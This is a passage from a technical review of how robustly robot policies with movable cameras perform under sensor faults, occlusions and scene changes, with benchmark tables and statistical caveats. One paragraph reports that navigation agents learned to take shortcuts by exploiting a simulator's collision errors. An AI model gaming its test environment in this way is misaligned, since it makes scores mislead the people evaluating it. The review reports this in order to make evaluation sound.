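Luo and colleagues ran ten trials of each policy on each of their real tasks. In the rack-cleaning task with nothing blocking the view, A-FAR succeeded seven times and π0.5 six times, which is no evidence that either is better. Across the three tasks with blocked views, A-FAR succeeded in 22 of 30 trials and π0.5 in 13. The 95% confidence intervals, 56% to 86% and 27% to 61%, overlap slightly, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. By a standard test, there would be only about a 2% chance of a difference at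 least this large if the policies were equally good.

Testing policies on the same starting scenes can also make small differences easier to detect. Suppose two policies each attempt 100 scenes, and one succeeds in 70 and the other in 60. If they attempted different scenes, the gap could easily be chance, because equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 14% of the time. But suppose they attempted the same scenes, and both succeeded in 55 and both failed in 25. Of the 20 scenes where their results differed, the first policy succeeded in 15. Equally good policies would split at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time. *ActiveArena* generated its starting scenes without running any policy and gave every policy the same ones. Matching scenes helps less with active agents than with classifiers, because active agents' observations can differ after the first movement.

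More test episodes don't remove the luck involved in training. In Spigler's first training run, the fixed-camera policy did much better than the active one on the signal-light task, at 88.5% to 65.6%. Each figure came from 96 episodes, and the two intervals did not overlap. Spigler then trained both policies twice more with different random seeds:

| Training run | Advantage of the active camera, signal-light task | Advantage of the active camera, average of five tasks |
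|---|---|---|
| 1 | −22.9 points | +8.3 points |
| 2 | +3.1 points | +21.9 points |
| 3 | +36.5 points | +22.9 points |

The Wilson intervals for the first run were correct, but they described only those two trained networks, not how results might change if the networks were trained again. The average across the five tasks favoured the active camera in all three runs, which is better evidence. But if we treat the three runs as a random sample, the 95% interval for that average advantage is about −2 to +38 points.

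### Can a simulator be trusted?

The simulated tests above are useful only if better performance in them means better performance on a real robot. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian and colleagues (2020) tested this for navigation. They scanned a laboratory to make a copy for the Habitat simulator, then ran nine navigation models in both the laboratory and the copy. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18 with the settings from a 2019 competition.

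The main cause was how the simulator handled collisions. An agent that hit a wall at an angle slid along it, and agents had learned to take shortcuts by sliding in ways a real robot could not. After the researchers adjusted the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844. These agents are long outdated, but any policy trained by reward in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

In 2026, *ActiveArena* compared four policies in its simulator and on a real robot, with 20 trials of each policy on each of eight real tasks. It trained them on 640 real demonstrations, so this tested whether the simulator ranks policy designs correctly, not whether a policy trained there works elsewhere. The order was the same in both:

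| Policy | Success in simulation, familiar scenes | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 16.9% | 23.8% |
| SaPaVe | 20.9% | 24.4% |
| MemER | 35.3% | 34.4% |
| ActiveArena-OFT | 63.0% | 55.6% |

This is encouraging, but the bottom two policies differed by a single success in 160 real trials, so their order means little.

Researchers have also begun to replace hand-built simulators with learned world models. A video model receives the robot's planned action and generates the images the robot would see next. The policy responds to those images, and the process repeats. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, published by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team in 2025, compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the team's policy and found that the model could predict which versions would do better.

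An active camera would be a harder test for such a model. When the robot in the card task turns its head, a model with no earlier image of the card has to generate its colour. The model must then show the same colour every time the robot looks back. Otherwise, a robot that checks its first reading could do worse than one that guesses. A conventional simulator avoids this problem because it stores the card's colour even when the camera is pointing elsewhere.

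## How do navigating agents cope with changed sensors and places?

A robot that explores a building moves its camera mainly by moving its whole body. Researchers usually test such robots on two tasks. In object-goal navigation, the robot has to find an object of a named type, such as a couch. In vision-and-language navigation, it follows a description of a route, such as "go towards the kitchen, and stop near the sink". In both tasks, the robot has to decide for itself when it has arrived. The distance that counts as arriving varies between studies, from 25 centimetres to 3 metres, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

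The usual score for efficiency is success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) × Σᵢ Sᵢ × Lᵢ* / max(Lᵢ, Lᵢ*)

Here N is the number of episodes, S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L is the distance the robot travelled, and L* is the shortest distance to the goal. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) sent three systems to find the same couch. One reached it in 84 steps and scored 0.74. Another detoured through the kitchen, took 181 steps and scored 0.33. The third collided too many times and scored 0.

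Turning on the spot doesn't affect SPL because it adds no distance, but walking to a doorway to look into a room can lower the score. SPL also compares the robot's path with the shortest path to the object, which is calculated using the object's location, so a robot that has to search for the object will rarely score close to 1.

### Three kinds of change

A robot's sensors, movement or surroundings may differ from those in training. In the formula for a trajectory's probability, a faulty sensor changes the observation model E, altered motion changes the dynamics T, and an unfamiliar building changes the starting state. Each of these changes alters the distribution of trajectories, even if the policy stays the same.

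A robot might have to find a television in a room whose doorway is 4 metres straight ahead. The doorway is 90 centimetres wide and the robot is 35 centimetres wide. The robot can step forward 25 centimetres or turn 30 degrees, so it normally reaches the doorway in 16 steps. A motor fault might then make every step veer 10 degrees to the right, although the robot still faces straight ahead.

1. After one step, the robot is 4 centimetres too far right, and the image has hardly changed.
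2. After eight steps, it is 35 centimetres too far right, and the doorway is about 10 degrees left of the image's centre.
3. If the policy keeps going straight, the robot hits the wall beside the doorway and never sees the television.
4. If it instead turns left after the eighth step, four steps bring it back into line. It turns right again and drifts another 19 centimetres before the doorway, which leaves just enough room to get through.

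A sensor fault can change a robot's route even when its motors work. If poor light makes a doorway look like a wall, the robot may turn into the kitchen instead. Its later images will then show the kitchen, even if the camera recovers immediately.

In an unfamiliar building, a robot's camera and motors may work, but the room beyond the doorway may be a bedroom without a television. The robot then has to search a layout its training did not cover.

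### Early tests with faulty cameras and motors

Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *RobustNav*, tested seven visual faults and four faults in movement. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in 60 simulated apartments without these faults, then tested them in 15 others. Some agents had to reach a given point and had a position sensor and compass. Others had to find an object without either. The table shows success rates for agents with a colour camera, and for agents that also had a depth sensor, which measures the distance to surfaces:

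| Fault | Reach a point, camera only | Reach a point, with depth | Find an object, camera only | Find an object, with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.5% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| Low light | 94.4% | 99.5% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Dirt or drops on the lens | 33.6% | 98.9% | 6.8% | 21.1% |
| Half the field of view | 42.5% | 89.1% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| Drift to one side | 95.7% | 93.4% | 29.7% | 34.1% |
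| One turning direction fails | 20.6% | 20.6% | 4.2% | 6.4% |

The depth sensor helped agents greatly when there was dirt on the lens, but the researchers had left the depth readings clean. Drift did little harm, probably because agents could correct for it as they went. When one turning direction failed, an agent could in principle have replaced one left turn with eleven right turns, but it had never needed to do so, and most attempts failed.

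The faults that most disrupted navigation differed from those that most disrupted image recognition. Grainy noise reduced a standard classifier's accuracy on photographs from 69.8% to 7.8%, while dirt on the lens reduced it only to 19.7%. But camera-only agents that had to reach a point succeeded just 33.6% of the time with dirt on the lens, compared with 67.4% with noise.

Agents with faulty sensors or motors also collided more often, and those looking for an object often stopped in the wrong place or failed to stop beside the target. With a blurred camera and drift together, object-seeking agents that had only a camera succeeded in 4.6% of episodes. Stopping them automatically when they reached the target would have raised that to about 18%.

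The researchers then let agents practise with the faults for about 166,000 steps. Camera-only agents that practised with rewards reached their target point 91.8% of the time despite dirt on the lens. Those without rewards practised recognising how an image had been rotated. This raised their success with dirt to 61.1% but lowered it with a cracked lens from 82.1% to 60.4%. These agents are long outdated, and later tests have used agents built on large pretrained models.

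### How much performance survives a bad sensor?

In *NavTrust*, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested seven more recent agents and also added faults to the depth sensor. Three follow route descriptions. NaVid and Uni-NaVid turn camera video directly into movements, without depth or a map, while ETPNav plans over a graph of places. The other four find objects. VLFM and L3MVN build a map from depth readings and use a pretrained model to choose which unexplored area to visit. WMNav combines views from all around the robot, and PSL uses only colour images.

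To compare agents with different abilities, the researchers calculated a retention score:

retention = (1/K) × Σₖ (success with fault k / success without faults)

L3MVN, for example, succeeded 50% of the time with a working depth sensor. With four different depth faults, it succeeded 2%, 25%, 34% and 51% of the time. Those average 28%, so its retention was 28/50, or 56%.

Across eight faults in the colour image, VLFM retained the largest share of its success, at 94%. On one set of route descriptions, Uni-NaVid retained 64% and NaVid 62%. These agents had a different task from VLFM, so their design doesn't fully explain the gap. But PSL, which has the same task as VLFM, also coped badly without depth. Its success rate fell by 27 points when the camera sometimes went black and by 31 points in low light with noise.

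VLFM's 94% does not cover depth faults, two of which had very different effects on the agents that used depth:

| Agent | Success without faults | With random depth noise | With false echoes from corners and shiny surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETPNav | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| WMNav | 55% | 49% | 47% |
| L3MVN | 50% | 2% | 34% |
| VLFM | 50% | 0% | 27% |

VLFM can interpret a poor colour image because its vision-language model learned from varied real photographs, but it still needs an accurate map to move through the building. Jiang and colleagues suggest that WMNav is more robust because its main decisions rely on colour images. This can't be the whole explanation, because ETPNav chooses its next waypoints from depth alone and lost only 3 points to the same noise. Perhaps its learned waypoint predictor tolerates errors that would fill a conventional map with false obstacles.

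### Training for known faults

Jiang and colleagues also tried to make ETPNav more robust. One method was data augmentation with faulty images. Another was distillation, in which a student network receives faulty inputs and learns to match the actions and internal features of a teacher that had trained with augmentation. The third added small trainable layers, called adapters, while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The table shows the resulting retention:

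| Training method | Colour faults | Depth faults |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new fault in each frame | 89% | 67% |
| Augmentation, one fault per episode | 92% | 72% |
| The same, with stronger faults | 94% | 75% |
| Distillation | 93% | 85% |
| Adapters | 33% | 89% |

Adapters, which required training only about 4% of the network's parameters, raised retention with depth faults from 62% to 89%. They worked badly with colour faults, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch with the image encoder. Results also differed widely between faults, which the averages don't show. With missing depth readings, ETPNav succeeded 51% of the time if the fault had changed every frame during training, but only 25% if one fault had lasted a whole episode. With random depth noise, it succeeded 33% of the time after the per-frame training and 59% after the per-episode training.

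Augmentation used the same types of fault as the test, so these results show how well it can prepare ETPNav for faults its designers expect. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had recommended keeping the test faults out of training for this reason.

In a robotics laboratory, Uni-NaVid and ETPNav each completed a route in 25 steps with clean images. Uni-NaVid failed both in low light with noise and when the camera sometimes went black. ETPNav completed the route under these conditions in 50 and 52 steps, respectively, and in 42 and 46 with augmentation. This agrees with the simulations, but one route in one laboratory is weak evidence about other buildings.

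*NavTrust* left altered motion to future work. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) had already studied it in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, by moving agents from an idealised simulator to one in which robots can collide, get stuck and fall over. Success rates fell by 34% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 50% success to 33%. The same agent also performed differently on humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots, mainly because their cameras were at different heights. One small model trained on data from all the robots worked across them and achieved the best result in the study.

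### One network or separate modules?

Moving an agent to a real home can change the images, the motion and the layout at once. Gervet and colleagues compared three designs in six homes the robot had never visited. The end-to-end system used a neural network to choose movements directly from images and other sensor readings. The modular system labelled the objects in each image, placed them on a map, chose a destination with a learned policy, and planned a path to it. The classical system worked the same way but always went to the nearest unexplored area.

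| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, learned exploration | 81% | 90% |
| Classical exploration | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

Each real-world figure comes from 60 episodes, so the difference between the modular and classical systems could be chance. Chance can't explain the end-to-end system's failure, although its simulation and real-world figures come from different versions. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten attempts in one real home, so for the six homes Gervet and colleagues used another version that had scored only 48% in simulation.

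They attribute the failure to the difference between simulated and real images. An object-labelling network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 out of 1 in simulation and 0.10 on real images. The modular system avoided most of this problem because its labelling network was trained on real photographs and its exploration policy saw only the map, where a couch looks much the same whether the home is simulated or real.

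Using a map makes an agent vulnerable to depth errors, which caused five of the modular system's six real-world failures. Mirrors and television screens produced false readings, and noise could make an open door appear blocked. VLFM's collapse in *NavTrust* is an extreme case of the same weakness.

*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two route-following systems on a wheeled robot in ten places, including a library, cafés and a garden. In simulation, CLASH had scored 66% and JanusVLN 61%, but the gap was wider on the robot. CLASH, which chooses waypoints and leaves the driving to a separate controller, succeeded in 51 of 100 episodes and collided in 7. JanusVLN, a single network that chooses each movement, succeeded in 22 and collided in 51.

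CLASH also had a 360-degree camera and a laser scanner that detected obstacles, while JanusVLN had one forward-facing camera. JanusVLN often began by turning the robot all the way round, which CLASH did not need to do. A collision ended the episode. In episodes without a collision, JanusVLN succeeded in 22 of 49 (45%) and CLASH in 51 of 93 (55%). Much of the overall gap may therefore come from differences in obstacle detection, and the test can't show how much is due to using separate modules.

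*StopWatch* (2026) cites the study by Gervet and colleagues as evidence that modular systems transfer better to real homes, but it follows the newer practice of turning a single vision-language model into the navigation policy. Dividing a system into levels doesn't guarantee robustness, since *VAMOS* (2025) reports that many earlier hierarchical models did worse than traditional modular systems in complex settings.

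Trained models now succeed more often than VLFM in simulation. In *GG-Nav*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report success rates of 72.3% for their own model, 69.2% for InternVLA-N1 and 63.6% for VLFM at finding objects in unfamiliar buildings. VLFM still had the highest SPL, 0.325 compared with 0.311 for GG-Nav, so it took more direct routes when it succeeded. GG-Nav also did better than InternVLA-N1 on a real four-legged robot. It chooses a point in the image and a separate controller drives the robot there, so it combines a trained model with a modular part. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) also notes that a system can be both trained and modular.

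Zhu and colleagues also found that a robot can get the right view and still fail to use it. They adapted InternVLA-N1 to find one particular object among several of the same type, and it failed in 373 of 500 episodes. In 254 of those failures, the target had appeared in the camera's images. In 153, the model missed the target because it appeared only briefly between decisions, in frames the model did not receive. In a separate comparison, giving a model all the frames between decisions raised its success rate from 20.8% to 36.8%.

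### Can movement repair a bad view?

Whether moving helps depends on the fault. Another angle may avoid a reflection, as with the glare on the card. Dirt on the lens moves with the camera, so it hides a different part of the room after each turn, and an agent that remembers several views can fill in the gaps. With random noise, repeated readings help more than a new angle. If the whole building is dark, every view may be poor.

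The most detailed evidence comes from research on adversarial patches, patterns designed to make a vision system misidentify a face or object. In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained one network to combine successive views and another to choose how the camera should turn. They trained the system on patches of random noise instead of real attacks, and it took up to four steps on simulated 3D faces.

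Without a defence, the patches that worked best from several angles made the system mistake one person for another in 89% of attempts. The researchers then added parts of their method one at a time:

| Defence | Success rate of these patches |
|---|---|
| Random movement with an ordinary recognition network | 77% |
| Random movement with a network trained to combine views | 31% |
| Learned movement with that network | 11% |
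| The same, also trained on random patches | 7% |

Moving at random was enough to defend against weaker patches, which succeeded only 4% to 8% of the time. Against the strongest patches, the system had to choose its views deliberately and combine them well. The full method recognised ordinary faces slightly better than the undefended system, at 90.5% compared with 88.9%. Active viewing helped less in simulated street scenes with patches on billboards. One type of patch lowered the object-detection score from 46.6 to 30.6 out of 100, and active viewing raised it to 39.4.

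The first system chose its views greedily and often returned to angles it had already tried. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, used reinforcement learning to plan over up to 16 steps for faces. The reward for each step was

rₜ = error before the new view − γ × error after it

where γ makes later results count slightly less. For 3D objects, this reduced the success rate of ordinary patches from between 59% and 100% to between 2% and 4%. When the attacker designed the patch with the defence in mind, it still succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 45% or more against the other defences. In a driving simulator, patches reduced a vehicle detector's score from 81 to between 28 and 39, while the active system stayed at about 82.

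An active camera could also succeed by moving to where the patch is barely visible. Yang and colleagues restricted the camera's angles in the face tests to prevent this, but in the object tests the camera could move up to 90 degrees to either side, and the patches covered only one side of each vehicle. Finding a clear side would be a sensible solution for a robot, but it would fail if patches covered every side. All these tests used simulated scenes and limited the number of steps, but did not otherwise account for the effort of moving. A navigating robot might have to travel several metres for a better view, or a wall might block its way.

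## Does a movable camera make robot manipulation more robust?

A movable camera lets a robot look around an obstacle, but its images can also differ from the training images in more ways. Turning the robot's head by ten degrees shifts the whole image from a head camera but barely changes the image from a camera above the table. Three benchmarks from 2026 test different kinds of change: where the objects and the robot start, when something blocks the view, and what the scene looks like.

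### A disturbed starting pose

Spigler used five tasks to compare the head camera with the fixed one. They were the card task, the signal-light task, finding a red cube in clutter, lifting a named object from a group of five, and finding a named object on a three-level shelf. For each of two simulated robots, GR1T2 and Reachy2, one π0 policy per camera learned all five tasks from the same 800 demonstrations. Each policy then attempted every task 96 times in each of three conditions:

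- In familiar conditions, objects started within the training range.
- In the second condition, they started in a larger area. The cluttered tasks, for example, used a strip of 20 by 70 centimetres instead of 10 by 50.
- In the third, random errors shifted the robot's starting pose, typically by about 10 centimetres for the hands and 10 degrees for the neck.

| Robot | Condition | Active camera | Fixed camera |
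|---|---|---|---|
| GR1T2 | Familiar | 47.1% | 38.8% |
| GR1T2 | Objects spread wider | 27.9% | 27.3% |
| GR1T2 | Starting pose disturbed | 1.9% | 10.0% |
| Reachy2 | Familiar | 38.8% | 13.3% |
| Reachy2 | Objects spread wider | 22.1% | 9.0% |
| Reachy2 | Starting pose disturbed | 11.2% | 8.3% |

On GR1T2, the active camera's advantage disappeared when the objects were spread wider and reversed when the starting pose changed. In the card task, the active policy's success rate fell from 87.5% to 2.1%, and the fixed-camera policy's fell from 59.4% to 12.5%. On Reachy2, the active camera never did worse than the fixed one, although its lead with a disturbed start could be due to chance. But Reachy2's fixed-camera policy had a low success rate even in familiar conditions, so it had less room to fall. With a disturbed start, it kept 62% of that rate, while the active policy kept 29% of its own.

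Spigler explains that disturbing the neck affects only the images from cameras that move with the head. The fixed-camera policy also received zeros in place of the neck's measurements, so its inputs did not show that the neck had moved, and the test was milder for this policy than for the active one. The demonstrations did little to prepare the active policy for the disturbance, because the operator began each recording with the neck at nearly the same angle.

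The active camera sometimes did better than the fixed one on GR1T2. Spigler also trained Diffusion Policy, a smaller network that produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random guess, separately on three of the tasks. With a disturbed start, it succeeded 24.0% of the time with the active camera and 16.7% with the fixed one. On the same three tasks, the π0 policies averaged 1.7% with the active camera and 13.5% with the fixed one. The π0 policies for GR1T2 trained for twice as many steps as those for Reachy2, which may explain part of the difference between the robots. The repeated training runs covered only familiar conditions, so the reversal comes from one training run per camera.

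The fixed camera in these tests never moved, but in a real workplace someone may knock it or mount it elsewhere. In *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026), a policy trained on one view succeeded 54% of the time from that view, but only 7% and 5% from two others. A policy trained on five views succeeded 66% to 77% of the time from each of the three. Training on varied views could also make a policy that uses a movable camera less sensitive to such changes in camera position.

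### Obstructions at unexpected times

In BAVO-Bench, by Luo and colleagues, two simulated arms manipulate the objects and a third carries the only camera. The five tasks are handing over a cube, stacking blocks, putting an object in a drawer, sliding a flat tool until its handle is free, and sweeping an object into a dustpan. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations per task, and in each one a panel blocked the camera's view at the start and again at two fixed stages of the task.

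The researchers tested the policies with the same schedule, with no panel, and with panels at unexpected times. In the last condition, a panel appeared at the start and up to six more times. Each trained policy attempted each task 20 times per condition. ACT is a small network that works from camera images, ManiFlow works from coloured 3D points, and A-FAR is their extension of ManiFlow. They trained π0.5 once and each of the others three times.

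| Policy | No panel | Panels at the trained stages | Panels at unexpected times, and more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 10.3% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| ManiFlow | 45.7% | 60.7% | 15.0% |
| A-FAR | 50.0% | 69.7% | 20.3% |

All four policies did worse with unexpected panels, and π0.5 almost never succeeded. They also did worse even when no panel blocked the view. The demonstrations had always included camera movements at the same stages, so the policies may have come to depend on the resulting views. A-FAR completed the sweeping task 91.7% of the time with the familiar panels but only 26.7% without them. The paper describes A-FAR as working without panels "without overfitting to the demonstrated occlusion-recovery routine", but this drop suggests some overfitting.

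The pattern was different on the real robot. ACT, π0.5 and ManiFlow all did better with a clear view than with obstructions at the trained stages. A-FAR succeeded in 20 of 30 trials with a clear view and 22 of 30 with obstructions, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers did not test unexpected obstructions on this robot.

The simulated test changes the timing and number of obstructions together, so it can't show which caused the collapse. An attempt lasts at most 20 seconds, so a robot might run out of time after seven obstructions even if it handled each one well. Testing two later panels at random times, and six at fixed stages, would separate the effects. BAVO-Bench also has no fixed-camera policy, so it shows how robots with movable cameras fail but not whether robots with fixed cameras would do better.

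### Why a good view may not lead to success

With unexpected panels, π0.5 completed only a fifth as many tasks as A-FAR, despite a similar visibility gain. It still reached an average of two of the five milestones in each task, compared with 2.6 for A-FAR.

Slow reactions may be one cause. A-FAR and π0.5 both carried out 15 steps, or 0.6 seconds of movement, before using another image. If a panel appears while the grippers are lining up two blocks, the arms may lose their alignment before the policy responds. No policy completed the stacking task under these conditions. ACT, which used a new image at every step, kept 64% of the success it had with familiar panels, while A-FAR kept 29% and π0.5 kept 10%. ACT also did slightly better than A-FAR on the drawer and sliding tasks. The policies differ in many other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of reaction speed.

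A robot also has to work out where the target is relative to its arms. When Luo and colleagues expressed A-FAR's input positions relative to the moving camera instead of the robot's stationary base, its visibility gain barely changed, but its success rate with unexpected panels fell from 23% to 11%.

The view may also need to include the robot's gripper. In *Towards Exploratory and Focused Manipulation with Bimanual Active Perception* (2026), one arm held a camera while the other worked, and each policy had 30 trials. Policies tended to fail unless that camera's view contained both the work area and the working gripper. BAVO-Bench's visibility measure counts only pixels of the target, so a camera could score well with the gripper out of view.

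### New backgrounds, lighting and clutter

*ActiveArena* tests whether active policies still work when the scene looks different. Its 35 tasks range from pressing a bell to inspecting the hidden backs of three blocks and arranging them by colour. Every policy learned from the same 100 demonstrations per task, then attempted each task in 50 familiar and 50 changed scenes, for a total of 1,750 attempts per policy in each condition. The changed scenes had new backgrounds, table textures and lighting, and denser clutter that could include the target objects of other tasks.

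The success rate of Fast-WAM, a model trained to predict future images as well as actions, fell from 35.6% to 2.1%, and that of π0.5 fell from 16.9% to 1.7%. The best policy, which remembers up to 12 past images, fell from 63.0% to 47.6%. Memory isn't the only thing that helps, because SaPaVe has none and still kept half its success, falling from 20.9% to 10.5%.

In 21% of its failures in the changed scenes, Fast-WAM never saw all the objects it needed. In 47% it saw them all but had lost at least one from view by the end, and in 32% it failed with all of them in view. For the best policy, the shares were 3%, 7% and 90%. The table converts the figures for both kinds of scene into shares of all attempts:

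| Policy and scenes | Succeeded | Never saw everything | Saw everything, but not at the end | Failed with everything in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, familiar | 35.6% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 33.6% |
| Fast-WAM, changed | 2.1% | 20.2% | 46.2% | 31.5% |
| Best policy, familiar | 63.0% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 33.9% |
| Best policy, changed | 47.6% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 46.9% |
| Best policy without camera control, changed | 0.2% | 97.1% | 0% | 2.7% |

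The best policy looked around almost as well in the changed scenes as in the familiar ones. Most of its additional failures happened with everything in view, so the new scenes mainly reduced its ability to use what it saw. Fast-WAM got worse at both looking around and using what it saw. If successes count as attempts with everything in view, it ended 69% of its attempts in familiar scenes with everything in view, compared with 34% in changed scenes. Its success rate in those attempts also fell, from 51% to 6%.

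Without camera control, the best policy succeeded in 6 of 1,750 attempts under familiar conditions and 3 of 1,750 under changed ones. It had one camera, which covered about 75 degrees, and no wrist cameras. Several fixed cameras might cover the whole 180-degree workspace, but the benchmark did not include that setup.

### Would more fixed cameras do as well?

*Learning to See While Learning to Act* (Wang, Saxena and colleagues, June 2026) compared fixed views with a wrist camera that moves as the robot decides what to do. The method, See2Act, starts with a wide view and a random guess at where the gripper should go. At each step it takes an image, improves the guess, and moves the camera closer to the guessed position. If that position is empty, the next guess can send the camera somewhere else.

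The researchers trained each method on 100 simulated demonstrations per task and tested it 50 times. The robot had to put a red block in a green bowl. Both were in the open in the first task, while in the others a bin or shelf hid the block, the bowl or both:

| Method | Nothing hidden | Block in a bin | Block and bowl in a shelf | Block in one of three bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed views together | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
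| Most confident of ten preset views | 54% | 22% | 2% | 64% |
| Ordinary policy with a wrist camera | 14% | 18% | 64% | 8% |
| Separate view planner (better of two) | 14% | 22% | 30% | 26% |
| See2Act | 96% | 96% | 72% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that extra fixed views do not solve the problem of hidden objects. But the policy with four fixed views also scored zero when nothing was hidden, so occlusion can't be the main reason it failed. Their own explanation is that such a policy has to learn positions across the whole workspace, which takes many more layouts. See2Act can learn from fewer layouts because its close-up images look similar wherever the object is.

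Tests of See2Act on a real robot support this explanation. In the first task, the robot had to take a part from a shelf and insert it with a tolerance of 1 to 2 millimetres. In the second, it had to return three parts to the shelf. With 50 simulated demonstrations per task, See2Act succeeded 95% of the time on both, while the fixed-view policy never succeeded. After training on 300,000 simulated layouts, the fixed-view policy reached 25% on the first task and 50% on the second. Choosing the most confident preset view gave 50% on both. Much more data therefore reduced the difference but did not eliminate it, and the close-up view probably mattered most for the precise insertion.

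See2Act had some advantages in these tests. In the three-bin task, it ran its whole search ten times and kept the run with the steadiest camera movement, while the view planners had 20 views for each action. The real-robot results include only trials where motion planning succeeded. See2Act needs a reachable path to every camera position, so leaving out planning failures may make it look more reliable than it would be in use.

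A better view did not help every policy. The policy used with the view planners succeeded in only 8% to 24% of trials even when the researchers put the camera at the ideal close-up position. It predicted positions relative to the room, while See2Act predicted them relative to the camera. This seems to contradict A-FAR's results, where coordinates relative to the robot's base worked better, but the two policies have different tasks. See2Act chooses one target position from a series of close-ups, while A-FAR has to follow a scene as its camera and arms move.

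See2Act also performed well from unfamiliar starting views after training from varied ones. Its success rates on two tasks were 97.5% and 95.6% from views within the training range, and 86.7% and 88.2% from a larger region. The larger region includes the training range, so some test views may have been familiar. Even so, the contrast with GR1T2's collapse suggests that varying the camera's starting pose in training is worthwhile.

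### When fixed cameras win

*RoboManipBaselines* (2025) reports the opposite ranking on eight simulated tasks. ACT did best with two fixed cameras, one in front and one at the side, and worst with only a camera on the hand. Adding the hand camera to a fixed one also gave relatively low success rates. The paper suggests that large changes in the hand camera's view make learning harder. The earlier tests by Chuang and colleagues likewise favoured fixed cameras when those cameras already showed what mattered. Using every camera at once did not rank among the top three set-ups on any of their tasks, according to *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026).

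In *Active Stereo-Camera Outperforms Multi-Sensor Setup in ACT Imitation Learning for Humanoid Manipulation*, Kühn, Schappler and colleagues (2026) found a large advantage for an active camera on a real humanoid. They recorded demonstrations with every sensor running, then trained policies on 14 sensor combinations. One task, with 242 demonstrations, was to pick up 15-millimetre cubes from random positions and put them in a box. Counting partial completion, policies using only the active camera scored 87.5%, compared with 10% for those using only a static wide-angle camera on the head. Adding one static view to a set-up with active, wrist and pressure sensors lowered the score from 68.1% to 41.5%, and the robot often froze as it approached a cube.

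The static camera's 10% comes from only six trials, and the operator saw through the active camera while recording the demonstrations, which may have favoured that camera. On a simpler can-sorting task, static and wrist cameras together reached 76.4%, compared with 94.4% for the active camera alone.

Extra cameras help most when they show something the others miss. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), a robot followed a suture using a side camera and a camera on its arm. Removing either one substantially lowered the success of all four policies tested. Without the side camera, the robot misjudged depth, and without the arm camera, it missed to the left or right. In *GuidedAttention* (2026), adding a right camera to the front camera made little difference to the paper's own method, while adding a left camera lowered its success.

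Wrist cameras may be a cheaper alternative, since they move with the hands and many robots already have them. Spigler tested three tasks in which the head camera could not help, such as reaching behind a screen. With wrist cameras, the policies succeeded 70.1% of the time on GR1T2 and 76.7% on Reachy2. In the red-cube task, wrist cameras alone reached 63.0%, averaged over both robots. Success was lower when the active head camera was added (45.9%) and lower still with the fixed camera instead (26.6%). The wrist-only policies had learned from demonstrations in which the operator deliberately searched with the wrists, so good search demonstrations may matter more here than the type of camera. Disturbing the starting pose cut these policies' average success on the three tasks to 14.6% on GR1T2 and 38.2% on Reachy2.

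*Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (2026) argues that two wide-angle wrist cameras already show most of what matters in two-armed tabletop tasks. With a fixed head view added, the policy can then need more data, because it has to learn which parts of the picture to ignore. Tasks away from the table may need the extra view. In *Pixel* (2026), a mobile robot completed an average of 82.0% of each task with head and wrist cameras, 66.5% with only wrist cameras, and 39.9% with only the head camera. When the robot took a jacket from a person to hang it up, the cloth could cover both wrist cameras.

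### When is a movable camera worth its cost?

The evidence favours starting with well-placed fixed or wrist cameras for work on an open table. A separately movable camera is more useful when the target may be inside or behind something, the workspace is too wide for the available cameras, or the task needs close-ups from different directions. In *Observer-Actor*, an active camera raised the success rate of behaviour cloning by 75% relative to static cameras when nothing blocked the view, and by 143% when something did.

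The extra hardware can be expensive. The third arm in Chuang and colleagues' system added an estimated $6,600. Moving the camera takes time, and See2Act is slower than fixed-view methods because it waits for a new image at every step. The policy also needs enough data to learn from the changing views. *ActiveGlasses* (2026) reports that combined head and hand movements make the images so varied that it is hard for a policy to learn useful patterns from a small dataset.

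The added fragility matters less if disturbances are rare. On GR1T2, the active camera raised the success rate by 8.3 percentage points in familiar conditions and lowered it by 8.1 when the starting pose was disturbed. If these were the only two conditions, the active camera would improve overall success as long as fewer than about half of the attempts began with such a disturbance. A robot that can return its head to a standard pose before each task should easily meet that condition. It is harder to plan for someone knocking the head during a task, and none of the three benchmarks tested that.

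## Which designs make these agents more robust?

A policy with a movable camera must handle images that change even when the scene doesn't, and objects that leave the view. The best evidence about which designs help comes from controlled ablations, which change one part of a policy and keep the rest the same. *ActiveArena* and the study by Luo and colleagues report the most detailed ablations for active cameras. Each used a single simulator. Each also trained every version only once, so the smaller effects could be due to chance.

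### When the view moves

A robot with a depth camera can keep a motionless object's position constant while the camera turns, by expressing positions relative to its base. It first turns each pixel into a point in front of the camera, then calculates

p_B = R × p_C + t

Here p_C is the point's position relative to the camera and p_B is its position relative to the base. R is the camera's rotation and t is its position, both relative to the base. In BAVO-Bench, the robot gets R and t from a fixed measurement of how the camera is mounted and the joint angles of the arm that holds it.

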